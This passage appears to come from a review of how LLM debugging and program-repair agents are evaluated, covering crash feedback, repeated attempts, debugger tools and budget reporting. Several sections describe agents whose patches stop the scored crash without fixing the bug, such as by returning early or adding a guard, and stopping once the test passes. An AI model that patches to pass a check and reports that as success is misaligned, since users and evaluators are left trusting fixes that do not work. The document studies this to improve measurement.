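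### Crash feedback and fresh attempts on kernel bugs

Live-kBench also shows what feedback from a test adds on real C code. Its agents can call a command, `run_kernel`, that builds the patched kernel, runs the crashing program and reports whether the crash is gone. Huang and colleagues ran the same agent with and without this command, three times each, on 534 kernel bugs:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
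|---|---|---|
| Crash stopped, average of the three attempts | 58.1% | 75.0% |
| Crash stopped, at least one of three | 71.5% | 85.6% |
| Patch matched the developers', average of the three attempts | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| Patch matched the developers', at least one of three | 21.5% | 21.9% |

According to the abstract, feedback improved the crash resolution rate by 29%, but the introduction gives 25%. The table supports the 29% figure, which is a relative increase equal to 17 percentage points. Feedback hardly changed the number of matching patches or the overlap between the files and functions the agent edited and those the developers edited.

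Without feedback, about 26% of the patches that stopped the crash also matched the developers' patch. With feedback, patches stopped roughly 90 more crashes per run through the benchmark, but only one or two more matched. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra patches suppress the crash without fixing the bug, for example by returning early. Others may be correct repairs that differ from the developers', since the matching rule is strict. Still, if the extra patches had been as good as the earlier ones, the match rate should have risen to about 19%.

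Making three fresh attempts instead of one had the opposite effect, raising the match rate by more than six points with or without feedback. In a longer experiment with ten attempts per bug, all with feedback, the share of bugs with at least one matching patch roughly doubled, from about 14% to 29%, while the share with at least one patch that stopped the crash rose from about 74% to 90%. For producing a repair like the developers', variety between attempts helped more than knowing that the crash had stopped. A developer would still have to pick out the right patch without an existing fix to compare against, which Huang and colleagues had.

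If every bug were equally hard, three independent tries at a 58.1% success rate would stop 93% of the crashes, but the real figure was 71.5%. For matching patches, the same calculation gives 39%, but the real figure was 21.5%. A three-try rate estimated this way from a published one-try rate will probably be far too high.

### A debugger that can run backwards

*DebugHarness* tests giving the agent better tools while keeping the budget limits fixed. Its agent, also called DebugHarness, works on the 200 C and C++ bugs in the original SEC-bench set. It can use the GDB debugger with an extension that shows the program's memory in more detail, and `rr`, which records a run so that the agent can replay it exactly and step backwards.

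Another mruby bug, CVE-2022-1286, is an example. When a Ruby program removes a method, mruby doesn't clear a cache entry that still points to it. A later call uses the stale entry and crashes, but by then the function that removed the method is no longer on the stack. With a recording, the agent can start at the crash, set the debugger to stop where the bad pointer last changed, and run backwards to find where the cache should have been cleared.

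Each run could take at most 75 steps and spend one dollar. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the results were:

| Tools available | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|
| GDB, memory display and replay | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |
| GDB only | 164 of 200 (82.0%) |
| No debugger | 154 of 200 (77.0%) |

Under the same limits, the agent solved 25 more bugs with the debugger and its extensions. They helped most when the cause of the bug came earlier in the run than the crash. Without the extra tools, the success rate fell from 91% to 71% for null-pointer bugs and from 87% to 71% for bugs involving memory the program had already freed. The rate for stack buffer overflows hardly changed, since the sanitizer report usually locates them well enough. The agent without a debugger solved five bugs that the other two versions missed, mostly because compiler optimization had made the debugger's information unreliable.

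These counts come from one run per version, so part of any difference could be due to chance. A gap of 25 bugs is probably too large for chance alone, but the 15-bug gap between the full tool set and plain GDB is more likely to be due to chance.

More steps helped little here too. The agent resolved more than 70% of the bugs within 30 steps, and its chance of resolving a bug fell sharply after 40. The average run with DeepSeek-V3.2 cost nine cents. Changing the model helped somewhat more, as GLM-5 resolved 94.5% of the bugs. Counting a bug as resolved if any of three models resolved it gives a best-of-three rate of 97.5%.

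### Retrying against the test that gives the score

DebugHarness rebuilds the program after each patch, replays the crashing input and runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. SEC-bench scores a patch by replaying the same crashing input, so the agent stops only when its patch has passed the scoring test or its budget has run out. DebugHarness's 89.5% success rate is the share of bugs for which it found a patch that stops the crash, whether or not the patch correctly fixes the bug.

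A simple model shows what this does to a success rate. Suppose that on each try an agent has a 20% chance of a correct patch, a 40% chance of a wrong patch that nevertheless stops the crash, and a 40% chance of a patch that doesn't stop it. It retries only in the last case:

| Tries allowed | Crash stopped | Patch correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 28% |
| 3 | 94% | 31% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% |

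With enough tries, the agent passes the test on every bug, but only a third of its patches are correct, because it stops at the first patch that passes. A larger budget can't fix this. In pjsip, for example, an agent that added the guard at the copy would see the crash disappear on its first test and have no reason to look at the decoder.

The model assumes that later tries are as good as the first. Live-kBench's agent did worse on later tries, and its additional passing patches almost never matched the developers' fix. Any edit that prevents the crash passes the kernel test, and an agent whose first idea failed may well just add a guard against the crash.

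The studies of small programs have the same problem. Arimbur and Farzandway and Ghassemi both gave the model the results of the tests that then decided whether it had succeeded. This does no harm when the tests are complete, but real projects rarely have complete tests.

PatchBench keeps part of the scoring secret. The agent receives the original crashing input and can replay it as often as it likes, but it never sees the other crashing inputs, the harmless inputs or the reference patch. This may also explain why a larger budget helped so little. OpenHands with GPT-5 never reached the five-dollar limit. It stopped the known crash in nearly every task but solved fewer than half, presumably because it ended its run once the only crash it could see was gone.

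### Knowing when to ask again

In a conversation, the user, rather than a test, has to check whether an answer is right. The researchers measured ChatDBG's 85% success rate by always sending a second query, whatever the first answer was, so nobody had to notice when that answer was wrong.

A real user who is satisfied with a wrong answer won't ask again. If users recognize a share *q* of the wrong answers and ask a follow-up only then, and if the follow-up rescues 18 of every 33 failures, the success rate is:

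```
67% + q × 18%
```

A user who spots every wrong answer reaches a success rate of 85%, and one who spots half of them reaches 76%. In Eladawy and colleagues' Java experiment, students given a deceptive patch submitted a plausible but wrong patch about two thirds of the time. If ChatDBG's users caught only a third of the wrong answers, the follow-up would bring them to about 73%. This is only an illustration, since the two kinds of advice differ.

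In the student programs, a wrong fix is fairly easy to notice, because the user can apply it, run the program and see whether the assertion still fails. Wrong fixes are harder to notice in C and C++, where so many of them stop the crash. To catch the truncated file name in GZIP, for example, a user would have to test a long name and check which file gzip opened, and someone who thought of that test might not have needed the second query.

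Users could also ask a follow-up every time, as the researchers did. That doubles the cost, and the model may abandon a correct answer when the user seems dissatisfied. Grading both answers in each dialog would measure how often this happens. Levin and colleagues report one rate for each configuration, so a right answer that turned wrong and a wrong answer that turned right would cancel out.

### Reporting success against budget

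Kiecker and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the number of repairs as a variable in the experiment and report it. For a debugging assistant, the natural way to do this is to plot the share of bugs solved against the budget. A single success rate is one point on that curve, and two tools measured at different budgets can't be ranked.

Measuring the success rate at several budgets or query counts can take little more work than measuring it at one. PatchBench ran each task once at the largest budget and used snapshots from that run to measure success at five budget levels. Ten independent runs per bug are enough to estimate the success rate for any number of fresh attempts up to ten, using the pass@k formula. For conversations, grading every answer as it arrives gives the success rate after one query, two queries and so on from the same dialogs.

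The unit of the budget needs a definition, because queries measure the user's effort, while steps and tokens measure the model's. Dollar amounts allow comparisons between models, but they change with prices and often leave out the cost of testing. In Live-kBench, an average run spent 5 minutes on the language model and 33 minutes building and running kernels. The researchers estimate that each kernel test costs $0.28, so at 1.77 tests per run, testing adds about $0.50 that a limit on model fees wouldn't cover. A limit can also look uniform but differ between agents. Shen and colleagues gave the agent Atlantis $5 for each of its four parallel parts, or $20 in total, and they warn that its results aren't directly comparable with the others'.

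A report should state the stopping rule alongside the unit. A run can end when the budget runs out, the agent decides it is finished, a test passes or a user is satisfied, and the curve means something different in each case. If a test ends the run, the report should also state whether the same test produces the score. Plotting stopped crashes and patches that pass hidden checks as two curves on the same axes would show the difference. Live-kBench's figures for one, three and ten attempts come close to this, although matching the developers' patch is a stricter standard than correctness.

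For ChatDBG on Python, such a report might look like this:

```
unit:            one user message, with unlimited debugger commands
cost per unit:   about $0.12 and 25 seconds
between tries:   no feedback and no new information from the user
stopping rule:   fixed in advance; the follow-up is sent in every dialog
success:         67% after one message, 85% after two
```

For C and C++, the success rate has been measured at only one number of queries, where 36% of answers repaired the root cause. Sending a second message in each session would add another measurement for about five dollars.
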